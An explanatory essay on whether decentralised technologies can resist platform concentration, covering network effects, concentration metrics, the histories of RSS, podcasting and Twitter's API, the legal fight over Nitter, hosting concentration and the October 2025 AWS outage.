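# Can decentralised technology resist the concentration of power in digital platforms?

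## What centralisation is, what produces it and how it is measured

The internet works through protocols, published sets of rules that let independently written programs exchange data. Nobody owns the protocols behind email or web pages, and anyone may run a server that follows them. In the early 1990s, much online activity took place on open systems with many separate operators, such as Usenet for discussion and IRC for chat. Most of that activity has since moved to platforms, services run by a single company that sets the terms on which users reach one another. Reddit, for example, does roughly what Usenet did, but one company owns it. Engineers have responded with designs that try to spread control out again, including social networks made of many small servers, personal data stores, blockchains and AI models that anyone can download. People disagree about whether these designs stay decentralised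 once large numbers of people depend on them, and partly about what "decentralised" means.

*Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), by the engineer Mark Nottingham, defines centralisation as the state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from an internet function. Rent here means income that a provider collects because users have nowhere else to go. The function may be as basic as assigning network addresses or as broad as social networking. Under this definition, a non-profit body with good governance still counts as a centralising entity, even if the governance makes it harmless. The document is RFC 9518, part of the series in which the internet's technical standards are published, but it is not a standard and presents only Nottingham's own views.

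Nottingham worries about centralisation because a company that all communication must pass through can watch it, cut people off, and stop others from launching new applications that would otherwise need nobody's permission. Its bugs also affect everyone at once. Nottingham adds that these harms are not automatic, and that a large operator may well keep a service running more reliably than a hundred small ones would.

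### Many machines, one owner

Engineers often use "centralised" in a narrower sense, to mean that a service depends on a single machine or cable whose failure would stop it. The remedy is to spread the work over many components, which large companies are very good at doing. In *Centralization is about Control, not Protocols* (2021), Henning Schulzrinne uses Amazon's cloud storage service S3 to show why this remedy does not change who controls a service. Suppose Amazon rebuilt S3 as a distributed hash table, in which many computers each hold part of an index and none needs the whole. The service might survive failures better, but customers would still have one supplier and no more say over its prices or how it works.

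Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, separates the same two things in *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, an essay republished by the Foundation for Economic Education. He defines "architectural" decentralisation as the number of physical computers in a system, and "political" decentralisation as the number of people or organisations that ultimately control them. A content delivery network, the fleet of servers that keeps copies of web pages close to readers, has many computers but one controller. Buterin adds a "logical" dimension, which is whether a system would keep working as two systems if cut in half. A blockchain would not, because everyone on it has to agree on a single record.

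Ownership matters even to someone who cares only about reliability. Nottingham notes that cloud companies keep spares for every part but generally run a single codebase under a unified control system, where a fault can affect all the spares at once. An outage at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 took down many popular websites and apps for several hours, according to IDM's *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet*. Buterin makes a similar point about blockchains, arguing that thousands of independent computers offer little protection if they all run the same program and it has a bug.

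### Three designs for spreading control

Federation is the oldest of the designs that recur in this field. Many independently run servers exchange messages, and their users experience one service. With email, for example, a user picks a server, can write to people on any other, and can in principle move later. Nottingham objects that federation allows many operators but does not ensure that there will be many. Running a mail server has become burdensome, largely because of junk mail, and most people now leave it to a few large providers. Federation is also voluntary, and many of the largest services built on the chat protocol XMPP do not let their users message people on other services.

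A peer-to-peer network removes the division between servers and users. Camarillo (2009), in *Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Architecture*, defines it as a system whose members both provide services to one another and request them, and adds that members must do some work that benefits only others. The standard example is BitTorrent, a file-distribution protocol that splits a file into pieces and has each computer downloading the file also upload the pieces it already has. But a peer-to-peer network may still have a central component. Napster, the early file-sharing service, relied on a central index of which users had which files. Camarillo still counts a system as peer-to-peer if newcomers have to enrol or find their first contacts through a central server, and whoever runs that server can control who joins.

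Unlike file sharing, distributed consensus requires strangers to agree on one record, such as who owns which coin. A blockchain is a ledger that its participants extend together and that none of them can quietly rewrite. If influence depended only on the number of participants, one person could create ten thousand fake ones and outvote everybody else, which is called a Sybil attack. Blockchains therefore tie influence to resources. Proof of work requires participants to show that they have spent computing power, while proof of stake requires them to put up assets they could lose. In both systems, these resources can become concentrated in a few hands, and influence with them. Nottingham points out that deciding on the design and writing the shared software also require coordination, which can centralise even while the ledger itself stays widely distributed.

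### Why users and operators gather in few places

The most commonly cited cause of centralisation is the network effect, the rise in a service's value to each user as more people use it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) distinguishes a direct form, as with telephones, from an indirect one, in which more users of a machine attract more software for it. Both make expectations self-fulfilling, because people join the network they think others will join. Economists call it tipping when a network wins because people expect it to.

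A simple example shows how strongly a large user base can keep people on a worse service. Suppose 90 people use service A and 10 use service B. Each person a user can reach is worth 1 to that user, and B's better quality is worth an extra 20. A user of A can reach 89 others, so staying is worth 89, while moving alone to B would be worth 30 (10 contacts plus 20 for quality), so nobody moves. A user of B gets 29 (9 contacts plus 20) and would get 90 by joining A. If all of B's users switch, everyone gets 99, although everyone would get 119 if all 100 people used B. From the original split, at least 61 of A's users would have to move together for each of them to gain anything.

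If the two services interoperate, users of one can communicate with users of the other. Staying on A then gives a user 99 and moving to B gives 119, whatever anyone else does. A's owner has gone from an advantage of 59 per user to a deficit of 20. Klemperer therefore expects large firms to prefer incompatibility and to defend it, using intellectual property where they can.

There is experimental evidence that people do get stuck in something like this. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students on TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. By the standard measure of consumer welfare, which takes everyone else's use as given, the platforms left students better off. The total turned negative once the economists included the harm that a platform's popularity does to people who stay off it. According to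 Brookings' *Product market traps in social media*, almost all the users in the sample were willing to pay for access, but many wished that the platforms did not exist. The sample is narrow, and the better alternative here is no platform at all, whereas in the earlier arithmetic it was a rival platform. Still, each student has good reason to use the platforms, even though many would rather get rid of them for everyone.

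Interoperability lets users reach people on other services but does little else, so it only partly reduces switching costs, meaning whatever time, data, contacts or features a user loses by changing provider. A user of A who would lose saved photos and familiar habits worth 25 has no reason to move for a gain of 20, even if every contact is preserved. Klemperer describes the resulting pricing as "bargain-then-ripoff", with low prices to attract customers and high prices once they are locked in. A firm with many captive customers earns more by overcharging them than by attracting new ones, so on this mechanism alone large market shares tend to shrink. Switching costs therefore seem to explain why a dominant service declines slowly better than they explain how it became dominant.

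Interoperability does not remove economies of scale, which may be the harder problem for open systems. Schulzrinne observes that most people want a service and have neither the skill nor the interest to run a system. Somebody has to run it for them, and much of that work is now dealing with spam, attacks, harassment and illegal material. Operators also have to comply with the law, often at a high fixed cost. If an abuse and compliance team costs a million dollars a year (an invented figure), that is one dollar per user for a service with a million users and a hundred dollars per user for a service with ten thousand. Opening a protocol does not reduce these costs and may increase them, because a federated operator has to deal with whatever other people's servers send.

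Data feedback is the idea that a big service learns from its users' behaviour, improves, and so attracts more users. Nottingham lists it among the ways centralisation reinforces itself. The best test so far, in web search, gives the idea only weak support. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much additional data improves results. They concluded that giving Google's click-and-query data to Microsoft might have only a limited effect on market shares.

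Defaults looked much more powerful in the same project. The economists ran a field experiment in which they required some people to make an active choice of search engine, paid some Google users to try Microsoft's Bing, and changed others' default to Bing. In the 2026 version of the study, requiring a choice barely raised Bing's share. Many of those paid to try Bing came to like it more and wanted to keep it. Many whose default had changed never switched back, apparently because they were not paying attention. Writing in ProMarket, the economists estimated that about a third of users were inattentive. Their model implies that removing all these user frictions would double Bing's share. People who change search engines lose no contacts and can reach a rival in a few clicks, so a lack of interoperability does not explain the frictions the economists found.

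### Three numbers for concentration

Concentration can be measured by adding up the shares of the largest few providers, but the total doesn't show how unevenly those shares are divided. *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong, the top five companies host 59% of the most popular websites. But the top two host 42% and 5% in Azerbaijan, compared with 33% and 12% in Hong Kong, so Azerbaijan relies more on a single company.

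The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use, is the sum of the squares of each provider's percentage share. Shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 give 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200, on a scale from near 0 to 10,000. Squaring makes the largest provider count most. Habib and colleagues derived nearly the same formula by calculating how much "work" it would take to turn the real distribution of websites among providers into one where every site has its own provider. The result equals the HHI on a scale of 0 to 1, less 1/n, where n is the number of sites. This difference is negligible for the 10,000 sites they examined in each country. Converted to the usual scale, their figures for web hosting in May 2023 run from 411 in Iran to 3,548 in Thailand, with the United States in the middle at 1,358. The threshold for "highly concentrated" is a convention. Habib and colleagues cite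 a US antitrust threshold of 1,800, while the measurement site Are We Decentralized Yet? gives 2,500.

That site also reports the Shannon index, which ecologists use to measure species diversity. The index multiplies each share, as a fraction, by its natural logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign. A higher value means the shares are more even, and the maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of providers. For the same four shares, the index is 1.09 out of a possible 1.39.

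The Nakamoto coefficient, which comes from the study of blockchains, is closer to a measure of power. *Quantifying Decentralization* (Srinivasan and Lee, 2017) defines it as the smallest number of entities that together hold 51% of a subsystem's capacity. If one provider holds 60%, the coefficient is 1.

The measures come apart when small providers change. Suppose the two providers with 10% each break up into twenty with 1% each:

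| Measure | Shares of 60, 20, 10, 10 | Shares of 60, 20 and twenty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 4,200 | 4,020 |
| Shannon index | 1.09 | 1.55 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 1 | 1 |

When small providers enter a market but the dominant provider keeps its share, the Shannon index alone can suggest a large gain in diversity. The HHI gives the newcomers little weight, although one of them may become the next serious rival. The Nakamoto coefficient is blunter still, since it is 1 whether the largest provider has 51% or 99%. It also depends heavily on what is counted. Srinivasan and Lee took the minimum across several subsystems, reasoning that an attacker needs to capture only one. They got 1 for both Bitcoin and Ethereum because most computers on each network ran the same program, but acknowledged that someone who regards shared software as harmless would get a different answer.

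None of these measures shows who the providers are. Turkmenistan has the second least concentrated web hosting of the 150 countries that Habib and colleagues studied, yet Russian companies host 33% of its popular sites and domestic companies 4%. The measures also miss common ownership, which the analyst has to add by hand. Are We Decentralized Yet? merges servers run by the same organisation before calculating concentration, and counting them separately would make the networks look much less concentrated. The most important omission is probably how easily users can leave. The implications of an HHI of 4,200 depend on whether users can take their data and contacts elsewhere.

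### Protocols, law or competition

*Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case for open protocols, and ease of leaving is central to it. Its author, Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, wanted social networking to work like email. A shared protocol would carry the posts, and many companies and charities would compete to offer interfaces and filters on top of it. A user could adopt a civil liberties group's moderation rules, adjust them, and drop them later. A new competitor would not need to rebuild Facebook's user base, because the users would already be reachable. Masnick knew that Gmail was very popular but did not think this defeated his argument, because a Gmail user who dislikes Google's handling of privacy can leave and still write to everyone, which constrains how Google behaves. Jack Dorsey, then chief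 executive of Twitter, cited the essay when he announced the Bluesky project that December, as Masnick (2019) recounted in the magazine Reason.

Masnick acknowledged that protocols had lost the first time because they were hard to make money from and because changing them required agreement among many parties, while a platform's owner could ship a new feature alone. To address the money problem, the essay proposed a cryptocurrency token that would gain value as more people used the protocol. Masnick conceded that much of the proposal was speculative and that such a system might be too fiddly for most people.

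Nottingham argues that open standards may be necessary to avoid centralisation but are not sufficient, because the causes are often economic or legal and lie outside a standards body's control. In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?*, a post from December 2023, Nottingham recalls starting the work in the hope that standards could make a difference, and losing much of that hope after looking at markets and incentives. Centralisation that engineers remove in one place also tends to reappear in another. For example, people saw the web as a decentralising force until large sites learned to exploit network effects on top of it.

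Schulzrinne goes further and doubts that protocol design is the most effective way to counter centralisation. He thinks projects that ignore spam, running costs and the law will produce systems that are more expensive and distributed in name only. He attributes much of the problem to weak antitrust enforcement, including the failure to require interconnection, and sees a supporting role for protocols in making interconnection and data portability feasible.

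*Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), by Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, gives the economic case for regulation. Incompatibility is often more profitable than compatibility, especially for a dominant firm, even when it is less efficient. Firms therefore probably choose it too often, and public policy should favour compatibility. Nottingham adds that a mandate, unlike a standard, legally binds companies. Legislators have begun to mandate interoperability, as in the EU's Digital Markets Act, but a mandate written without engineers could conflict with how the internet works.

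Farrell and Klemperer concede that rivals who cannot share a market may compete harder to win it, and that this competition "for the market" can sometimes replace the ordinary kind. Those who would leave the matter to competition start from this concession. A few economists, including Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubt that network effects matter much in general, though Klemperer thinks this is probably a minority view. The International Center for Law & Economics has similarly told the UK's competition authority that the belief that scale, network effects and data entrench Google rests more on regulatory orthodoxy than on solid evidence, and that search is more contested than past market shares suggest. The search experiment supports this side on data but weakens its case on defaults, because a third of users never think about their search engine and so exert little competitive pressure.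 The experiment also challenges some regulators, since Allcott and his colleagues doubt that choice screens or data sharing, both popular remedies, would change market shares much.

Some centralisation is arguably worth having. Certain functions need it, such as the Domain Name System, which turns names into network addresses and has a single root so that a given name leads everyone to the same place. Other functions don't require centralisation but can benefit from it. Scale can lower prices, specialists are better at handling risky work such as card payments, and the public can monitor one prominent institution more easily than hundreds of obscure ones. Schulzrinne gives the example of peer-to-peer storage, where researchers struggled for years with members who cheated or took without contributing, and found no very effective solution. A company offering storage can charge its customers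 and remove those who misbehave.

Nottingham treats the line between useful and harmful centralisation as a matter of judgement. He suggests that centralisation is most worrying when people do not broadly regard it as necessary or beneficial, when nothing holds the operator to account, and when users cannot displace the incumbent. People disagree even about how the Domain Name System fares on these tests. Many engineers are content for ICANN, a body that represents governments, operators and users, to oversee the root. Others consider its authority illegitimate and would put the names on a blockchain.

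## How a few services came to dominate the open web

The web's designers standardised very little, which helped it spread. Tim Berners-Lee, who began the project at the physics laboratory CERN in 1989, specified an address format for pages (the URL), a protocol for browsers to request pages from servers (HTTP), and a format that lets pages link to one another (HTML). CERN gave up its rights to the software in 1993. Since then, anyone with a server has been able to publish a page and link to other people's pages without permission. Companies later built large businesses on functions these standards did not cover, especially identity, contact lists, search and payment.

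### What the standards left out

The internet has no built-in way for people to know who or what they are connecting to, as Cameron complained in *The Laws of Identity* (2005) while working on identity systems at Microsoft. Every website therefore had to create its own accounts and passwords. That year Brad Fitzpatrick, the founder of the blogging site LiveJournal, released OpenID, which let people log in to one site with an address from another. Many users found it odd to type a web address where they expected a username, and large sites were more willing to issue identities than to accept those issued by rivals. Facebook's login button, released in 2008, took one click and could share the user's name, photo and friends with the site. Google soon had a similar button. These buttons are convenient, but they let the company see where its users log in, and someone who loses a Google account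 can also lose access to the sites they use it to log in to.

Fitzpatrick also wanted to free contact lists from the sites that held them. *Thoughts on the Social Graph* (2007), which Fitzpatrick wrote with David Recordon, starts from the problem that people had to declare their friends again on every new site because there was no comprehensive, decentralised record of who knew whom. Fitzpatrick thought this record should be a common resource that rival services could build on. Google, which had hired Fitzpatrick, opened a service for looking up public connections in 2008 and closed it in 2012.

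Privacy was one reason the idea struggled. Pinboard's *The Social Graph Is Neither* (2011), an essay by the owner of a bookmarking site, objects that people keep some relationships secret for good reason, and that somebody would have to maintain the permissions on every link. In a passage that Boing Boing (2011) quoted, the essay concludes that people can have a communally owned graph or good privacy controls, but not both. Facebook could at least offer privacy settings, because it held all the contacts itself. It also let outside developers read some of them. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz that also collected their friends' data, affecting up to 87 million users in all, and some of the data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook had already stopped apps from collecting friends' data in this way by the time this became a scandal in 2018.

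The web lacked built-in search because its links run in one direction. Its protocols don't provide a list of pages on a subject, or even of the pages that link to a given page, so somebody has to download the web and build an index. Google's founders showed in 1998 that links could help rank the results, since a page that many prominent pages link to is probably worth reading. Crawling and indexing the web costs about the same whether a thousand people or a billion use the result, so the cost per search is much lower for a large company. Google also pays browser and phone makers to make its search engine the default.

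The designers of HTTP left room for payments. When a browser requests a page, the server replies with a numbered code, such as 404 for a page it cannot find. The designers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", for digital cash or very small payments, but no standard way of using it exists, according to MDN's *402 Payment Required*, a reference page for web developers. AEI's *402 payment required* attributes the long delay to the primitive payment systems of the early web, the success of advertising, and the failure of any standards body to agree on an implementation. In 2000, the writer Clay Shirky suggested another reason, that people dislike deciding whether each page is worth a cent. If Shirky was right, a standard would not have been enough. Interest has revived because AI agents could make such decisions and payments automatically. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's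 main standards body, defines a payment scheme for the code, but such drafts have no official standing.

### Cookies, profiles and auctions

Advertising let a site earn money without charging readers. Early sites sold advertising as newspapers did, charging for space on a page. That changed with the cookie, a short piece of text that a browser stores for a site and sends back with every later request. Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser company Netscape, devised it in 1994. HTTP treats each request as if it were the first, so a shop needed something like a cookie to keep track of what a customer had put in the basket.

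A page can also load images or scripts from another company's server. When someone opens a news article containing an advertising company's image, the browser requests the image from that company, sends back the company's cookie and usually reveals which site the reader is on. If the company also has code on a shoe shop's site and a health site, it receives the same cookie from all three and can join the visits into a profile without learning the reader's name. Facebook and Google, whose code appears on a large share of websites, can often link the visits to the reader's account.

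The profile becomes valuable when someone sells advertising space. As the page loads, the publisher's software sends an exchange a description of the page, the device, the rough location and the reader's identifier. The exchange passes this to many bidding programs. Each program looks up the identifier in its own records, estimates the value of showing this person an advertisement, and returns a bid, all in a fraction of a second. Facebook runs a similar internal auction for space in its own apps.

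Suppose a shoe shop makes $40 on each sale. If one in 20,000 ordinary readers buys shoes after seeing its advertisement, a thousand views are worth $2 to the shop. If one in 2,000 of the people who looked at its shoes yesterday buys a pair after seeing the advertisement, a thousand views by them are worth $20. A shop that cannot tell the two groups apart has to bid something close to the average, which will be much nearer to $2.

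The price also rises with the number of bidders. In a common form of auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If *n* advertisers each value the space at a random amount between $0 and $10 per thousand views, the expected price is 10 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is $3.33 with two bidders and $8 with nine. More advertisers will take the trouble to learn a large service's system than a small one's, so the large service tends to earn more from each user. It also learns faster which advertisements work. If one view in 20,000 leads to a sale, a site with a million views gets 50 sales, too few to show which kinds of reader respond, while a platform with a billion views gets 50,000.

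More data does not always raise the price of an ad. In *Online Advertising* (2010), the economists Jonathan Levin and Paul Milgrom pointed out that very fine targeting can leave only one serious bidder for a particular user, and that bidder then pays little. Prices also depend heavily on how wealthy the users are. In the last quarter of 2023, Meta earned about $68 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada and less than $6 in the Asia-Pacific region, a gap that differences in tracking cannot plausibly explain.

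### How much is the tracking worth?

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is the best-known account of this business. Zuboff dates its invention to the early 2000s, when Google was under pressure from investors to make money. Google had been using records of people's searches to improve its results. It then found that the records it did not need for this, which Zuboff calls "behavioural surplus", could predict who would click on which advertisement. On this account, advertisers buy predictions of behaviour made from users' data. Companies that sell these predictions want ever more data from ever more parts of life, and eventually have an incentive to steer behaviour, because this makes it easier to predict.

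Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff believes too much of what advertising companies tell their customers about how well they can persuade people. Doctorow agrees that the surveillance is harmful but thinks monopoly explains more of the companies' power, because a company that controls what most people see in search results does not need to control their minds. Much of Google's revenue comes from search advertisements, which depend heavily on what the person has just typed and would be valuable even without a profile of that person.

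Estimates of how much tracking adds to revenue vary widely. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) examined millions of advertisements at a large American media company and found that, after allowing for other differences, a usable cookie raised the publisher's revenue by about 4%. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that advertisements shown to people who had opted out of behavioural targeting fetched 52% less than those shown to comparable people who had not. In a 2019 experiment, Google disabled third-party cookies for a random part of its traffic, and average revenue from that traffic fell by 52% across 500 large publishers.

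Google's experiment has the cleanest design, although Google had an interest in the answer. But it measures what happens when only some readers become untrackable, so advertisers can move their money to the others. If every reader became untrackable, advertisers would still have to spend that money somewhere, and the total might fall by much less than 52%. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO dropped tracking cookies in 2020 and reported that its advertising revenue rose, though one publisher's experience is weak evidence for the whole market.

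The data does seem to be worth something to advertisers. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2022), Wernerfelt and colleagues, some of whom had worked at Meta, used experiments on Meta's platforms to estimate that losing data from other companies' sites and apps would raise the median cost of winning a new customer by 37%, from about $44 to $60. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites, and Meta said this would cost it around $10 billion in 2022. Meta's revenue fell by about 1% that year and then grew by 16% in 2023. The recovery suggests that a platform with billions of its own users can replace much of what it loses when tracking elsewhere becomes harder, though it isn't proof, because many other things changed in those years. Smaller publishers, who know little about their readers,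 have fewer ways to replace the data, so restrictions on tracking could make advertising more concentrated.

### RSS and Google Reader

Before most people followed one another on platforms, many followed websites through RSS, an open format that Netscape introduced in 1999 and the programmer Dave Winer did much to develop. A site publishes a file, called a feed, that lists its latest items. A reader program downloads the file every so often and shows anything new. Subscribers need no account, and the site's owner does not learn who they are. This is good for privacy but makes targeted advertising difficult.

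Google Reader, a free web-based reader that Google launched in 2005, became the most popular way to use these feeds. It also recorded which items a person had read on each device, and other companies' apps came to rely on it for that. NewsGator, an older competitor, closed its own online reader in 2009 and moved its apps over to Google's. Much of an open system now depended on a single free product. In 2011 Google removed Reader's sharing features in favour of its new social network, Google+. In March 2013 it announced that Reader would close on 1 July because fewer people were using it.

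Users lost very little by the standards of platform closures. They could export their subscriptions in an open format and load them into another reader, and the feeds themselves were unaffected. Feedly, a competitor, reported half a million new users within two days. Yet RSS never regained its earlier prominence. Some bloggers blame Google because it made it hard for anyone to charge for a reader and then closed its own. But the decline probably had more to do with features that RSS lacked. Facebook and Twitter offered replies, friends and an easy way for newcomers to find things to read. Twitter dropped its own RSS feeds in 2013, and Apple and Mozilla eventually removed feed readers from their browsers. Being able to switch readers easily protected people who already used RSS, but it gave nobody else a reason to start.

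### Podcasting, the feed that lasted

A podcast is an RSS feed in which each item includes the address of an audio file. Apple added podcasts to iTunes in 2005 and soon had the most important directory, but the directory only pointed to feeds on other companies' servers. A publisher who changed hosting companies could redirect the old feed address to the new one and keep the audience. This is an example of credible exit, the practical ability to leave a provider while keeping one's identity, data and contacts. Listeners had credible exit too, because almost any podcast app could play almost any show.

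Podcasting seems to have stayed open longer than text feeds partly because Apple earned its money from devices and had little need to control advertising. Hosts could also read out advertisements themselves, which required no profile of the listener. Talk shows lose little if listeners cannot reply to one another, so network effects were weaker than in social networking.

Starting in 2019, Spotify tried to change this by buying podcast companies and paying for exclusive shows. The largest, *The Joe Rogan Experience*, became exclusive in 2020 and returned to other services in 2024, after Spotify decided that wider distribution and the advertising it brought were worth more. Exclusivity had limited success with listeners who could get thousands of other shows anywhere.

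Video has challenged the open podcast feed more effectively. YouTube said in early 2025 that more than a billion people a month watched or listened to podcasts there. In surveys by Edison Research, about a third of weekly podcast listeners in the United States named YouTube as the service they used most, ahead of Spotify and Apple. Google closed its Google Podcasts app in 2024 and directed users to YouTube Music. A show on YouTube reaches people through YouTube's recommendations, and its maker cannot redirect subscribers to another company's server. In October 2025 Spotify and Netflix announced that Netflix would carry some of Spotify's video podcasts from early 2026, and that full episodes of those shows would leave YouTube. The open feed still carries most audio podcasts, but in video, the growing part of the business, companies negotiate over who may carry each show, as they do in television.

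### Twitter's interface, from open to closed

For some years Twitter resembled an open protocol, although it never was one. In 2006 the company published an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that let other people's programs read and post tweets. Outside developers built many of the early phone apps. As Masnick recounts in Techdirt's *X Kills Nitter And Xcancel*, Twitter eagerly supported these developers until commercial pressure led it to close the interface. People who read tweets in outside apps might not see Twitter's advertisements, and Twitter learned less about what they read. In 2011 it told developers to stop building apps that imitated its own, and in 2012 it limited most new ones to 100,000 users. Dorsey later called the closure a mistake and started the project that became Bluesky.

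Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. By the time he renamed it X in July 2023, the company had banned third-party apps, set high prices for its API, and made people log in to see much of the site. A few unofficial ways to read posts remained. Nitter, a volunteer project that began in 2019, displayed them without an account, advertisements or scripts, and anyone could run a copy. Its developer, known as zedeus, said it had millions of users and a peak of 114 public copies, according to Privacy Guides' *X.com Sends Privacy Frontend Nitter a Cease and Desist* (2026). A reader could replace "x.com" in a link with the address of Nitter or of XCancel, the best-known site that ran on its code, and see the same post. Journalists and researchers used these sites, and many Wikipedia citations linked to them.

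On 24 August 2026 X sent letters demanding that Nitter and XCancel shut down permanently, and gave Nitter until the following afternoon. Both went offline. *Twitter Shuts Down Nitter* (Tsai, 2026) records that by 7 September twelve copies of Nitter were working and zedeus had announced that the project would continue "following legal advice". It adds that XCancel also came back, but suspended its service again within days, citing a new development in the legal proceedings that it could not discuss. Engadget reported the shutdowns on 15 September in *X-viewing services Nitter and XCancel shut down after threats of legal action* (Washenko, 2026).

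Nitter ran as more than a hundred copies, which gave its users some protection if one server failed but almost none against X, because every copy got its posts from X's computers. In Buterin's terms, Nitter was architecturally but not politically decentralised. Techdirt's Mike Masnick contrasts this with Bluesky, whose protocol lets independent apps read the same posts without needing a single company's permission. Masnick sits on Bluesky's board, so he has an interest in the comparison.

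### The law as a barrier

Programmers can often make one service work with another whether or not its owner agrees. Doctorow calls this "adversarial interoperability" and argues that the law has done as much as technology to stop it. Nottingham cites him on this point and lists legal prohibitions on interoperability, alongside network effects, as a way large websites became dominant. According to Doctorow, Facebook benefited from the technique when it was small. It gave people leaving MySpace a program that logged in to their old accounts and fetched their waiting messages, so they could move without losing touch with friends who had stayed.

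Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's contacts and messages from several social networks, including Facebook, using their passwords with their permission. In 2008 Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network addresses, but Power got round the block. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Power had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, by continuing after the letter, even though its users had consented. Other laws can have a similar effect. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 restricts breaking digital locks, even where copying the material behind them would be legal, and a platform can sue over breaches of its terms of service.

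X's letter to Nitter relied on a Texas law against harmful access to computers and on federal trademark law. Techdirt dismisses both theories. Nobody used Nitter thinking it was X, and in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* the Ninth Circuit held that the federal anti-hacking law probably did not cover the automated copying, or scraping, of pages that anyone could view. X also lost an earlier suit against the scraping company Bright Data. Appeal judges appeared sceptical of X's arguments in another case, over two nonprofits that scraped tweets to study hate speech, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

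But the letter also accused Nitter of using X accounts and session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. If it did, *hiQ* is a weaker comparison, because that case concerned pages anyone could view without logging in, and *Power Ventures* may be a closer one. Even hiQ eventually lost, because LinkedIn's user agreement forbade scraping. Masnick's stronger point is that X does not have to win in court, because a volunteer cannot afford to fight the case.

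Platforms have some reason to restrict access. A commenter on Tsai's blog argued that Nitter in effect bypassed X's defences against scraping, so other companies could use it to collect data in bulk. Another replied that the public copies of Nitter had their own defences. Scraping can also do harm, as when Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks to build a face recognition service. In Pixel Envy's *Nitter's Developer Says X Sent a Cease and Desist* (2026), Nick Heer nevertheless finds it hard to take the objection seriously from X and Meta, which have scraped other people's sites on a vast scale. Doctorow argues that privacy law should determine which data anyone may collect, and that a platform that benefits from keeping competitors out should not make that decision alone.

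### Hosting, delivery and certificates

A website also depends on companies its readers may never have heard of. Someone has to host the site, answer DNS queries with its network address, and issue the certificate that lets browsers verify its identity when they set up an encrypted connection. Many sites add a content delivery network, which speeds up their pages and absorbs attacks that flood a site with traffic. Scale matters in absorbing attacks, because the defender needs more capacity than the attacker. Cloudflare offers a free plan to small sites. It reported blocking an attack of 29.7 terabits per second in 2025, more than an ordinary hosting company could have withstood.

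Habib and colleagues also identified who provides these services. In May 2023 they looked up about 588,000 different domains, taken from Google Chrome's lists of popular sites in the 150 countries. For each domain they recorded the company that delivered the page, the company that answered DNS queries, and the certificate authority. If Cloudflare delivers a page that is stored elsewhere, the study counts Cloudflare as the host. They repeated the hosting measurements from inside most of the countries and got very similar scores (a correlation of 0.96). The study weights all 10,000 sites in a country equally, so it does not show what share of traffic each company handles.

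| Layer | Providers found | Mean HHI | Most concentrated | Least concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting and delivery | about 12,400 | 1,429 | Thailand (3,548) | Iran (411) |
| DNS | about 10,000 | 1,379 | Indonesia (3,757) | Czechia (391) |
| Certificates | 45 | 2,007 | Slovakia (3,304) | Taiwan (1,308) |

Cloudflare was the largest host in every country except Japan, where Amazon was. It delivered 60% of popular sites in Thailand and 29% in the United States. The combined share of Cloudflare and Amazon is strongly correlated (0.90) with how concentrated a country's hosting is, whereas the share of other large global companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Akamai, has little to do with it. The number of providers also matters little, with 328 in Thailand and 444 in Iran. Local companies usually make hosting less concentrated, but some have large shares themselves, such as SuperHosting.BG,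 which had 22% of popular sites in Bulgaria.

Certificates follow a different pattern. Seven authorities issue the certificates for 98% of the sites. Slovakia and Czechia have some of the least concentrated hosting in the world and the most concentrated certificates. In Slovakia, 55% of sites use Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates. Countries in Eastern Europe with many local hosts rely on it heavily, and it probably makes small hosts cheaper to run. Habib and colleagues add that some concentration among certificate authorities is good for security, because many small authorities struggle to meet the technical requirements and each additional authority is another target for attackers.

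When the hosting study was repeated in May 2025, little had changed overall, but Cloudflare's share had risen by an average of 3.8 percentage points. In Brazil it rose from 36% to 46%, and the country's HHI rose from 1,446 to 2,354. In Russia, by contrast, domestic companies' share rose from 50% to 56% after the invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed. Some of these changes may reflect differences in which sites were popular. The study does not establish why sites choose large providers, but bundling is probably part of the reason. A site that uses Cloudflare for delivery usually has to use its DNS as well, and hosting companies often select the certificate authority.

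Concentration looks somewhat lower across a wider range of sites. *Traffic Centralization and Digital Sovereignty* (2023) examined the DNS records of the million most popular domains for three months from December 2022. On average, the ten largest of about 3,000 providers served 30% of these domains.

### The outages of late 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's automated DNS system left one of its databases without a working address in Northern Virginia, the company's oldest and busiest cloud region. Software that needed the database could not connect to it, and other Amazon services that relied on it began to fail. Snapchat, Roblox, Fortnite and the payment app Venmo had problems, as did Amazon's own Ring doorbells and, in Britain, Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, also went down. Amazon took about 15 hours to restore all services.

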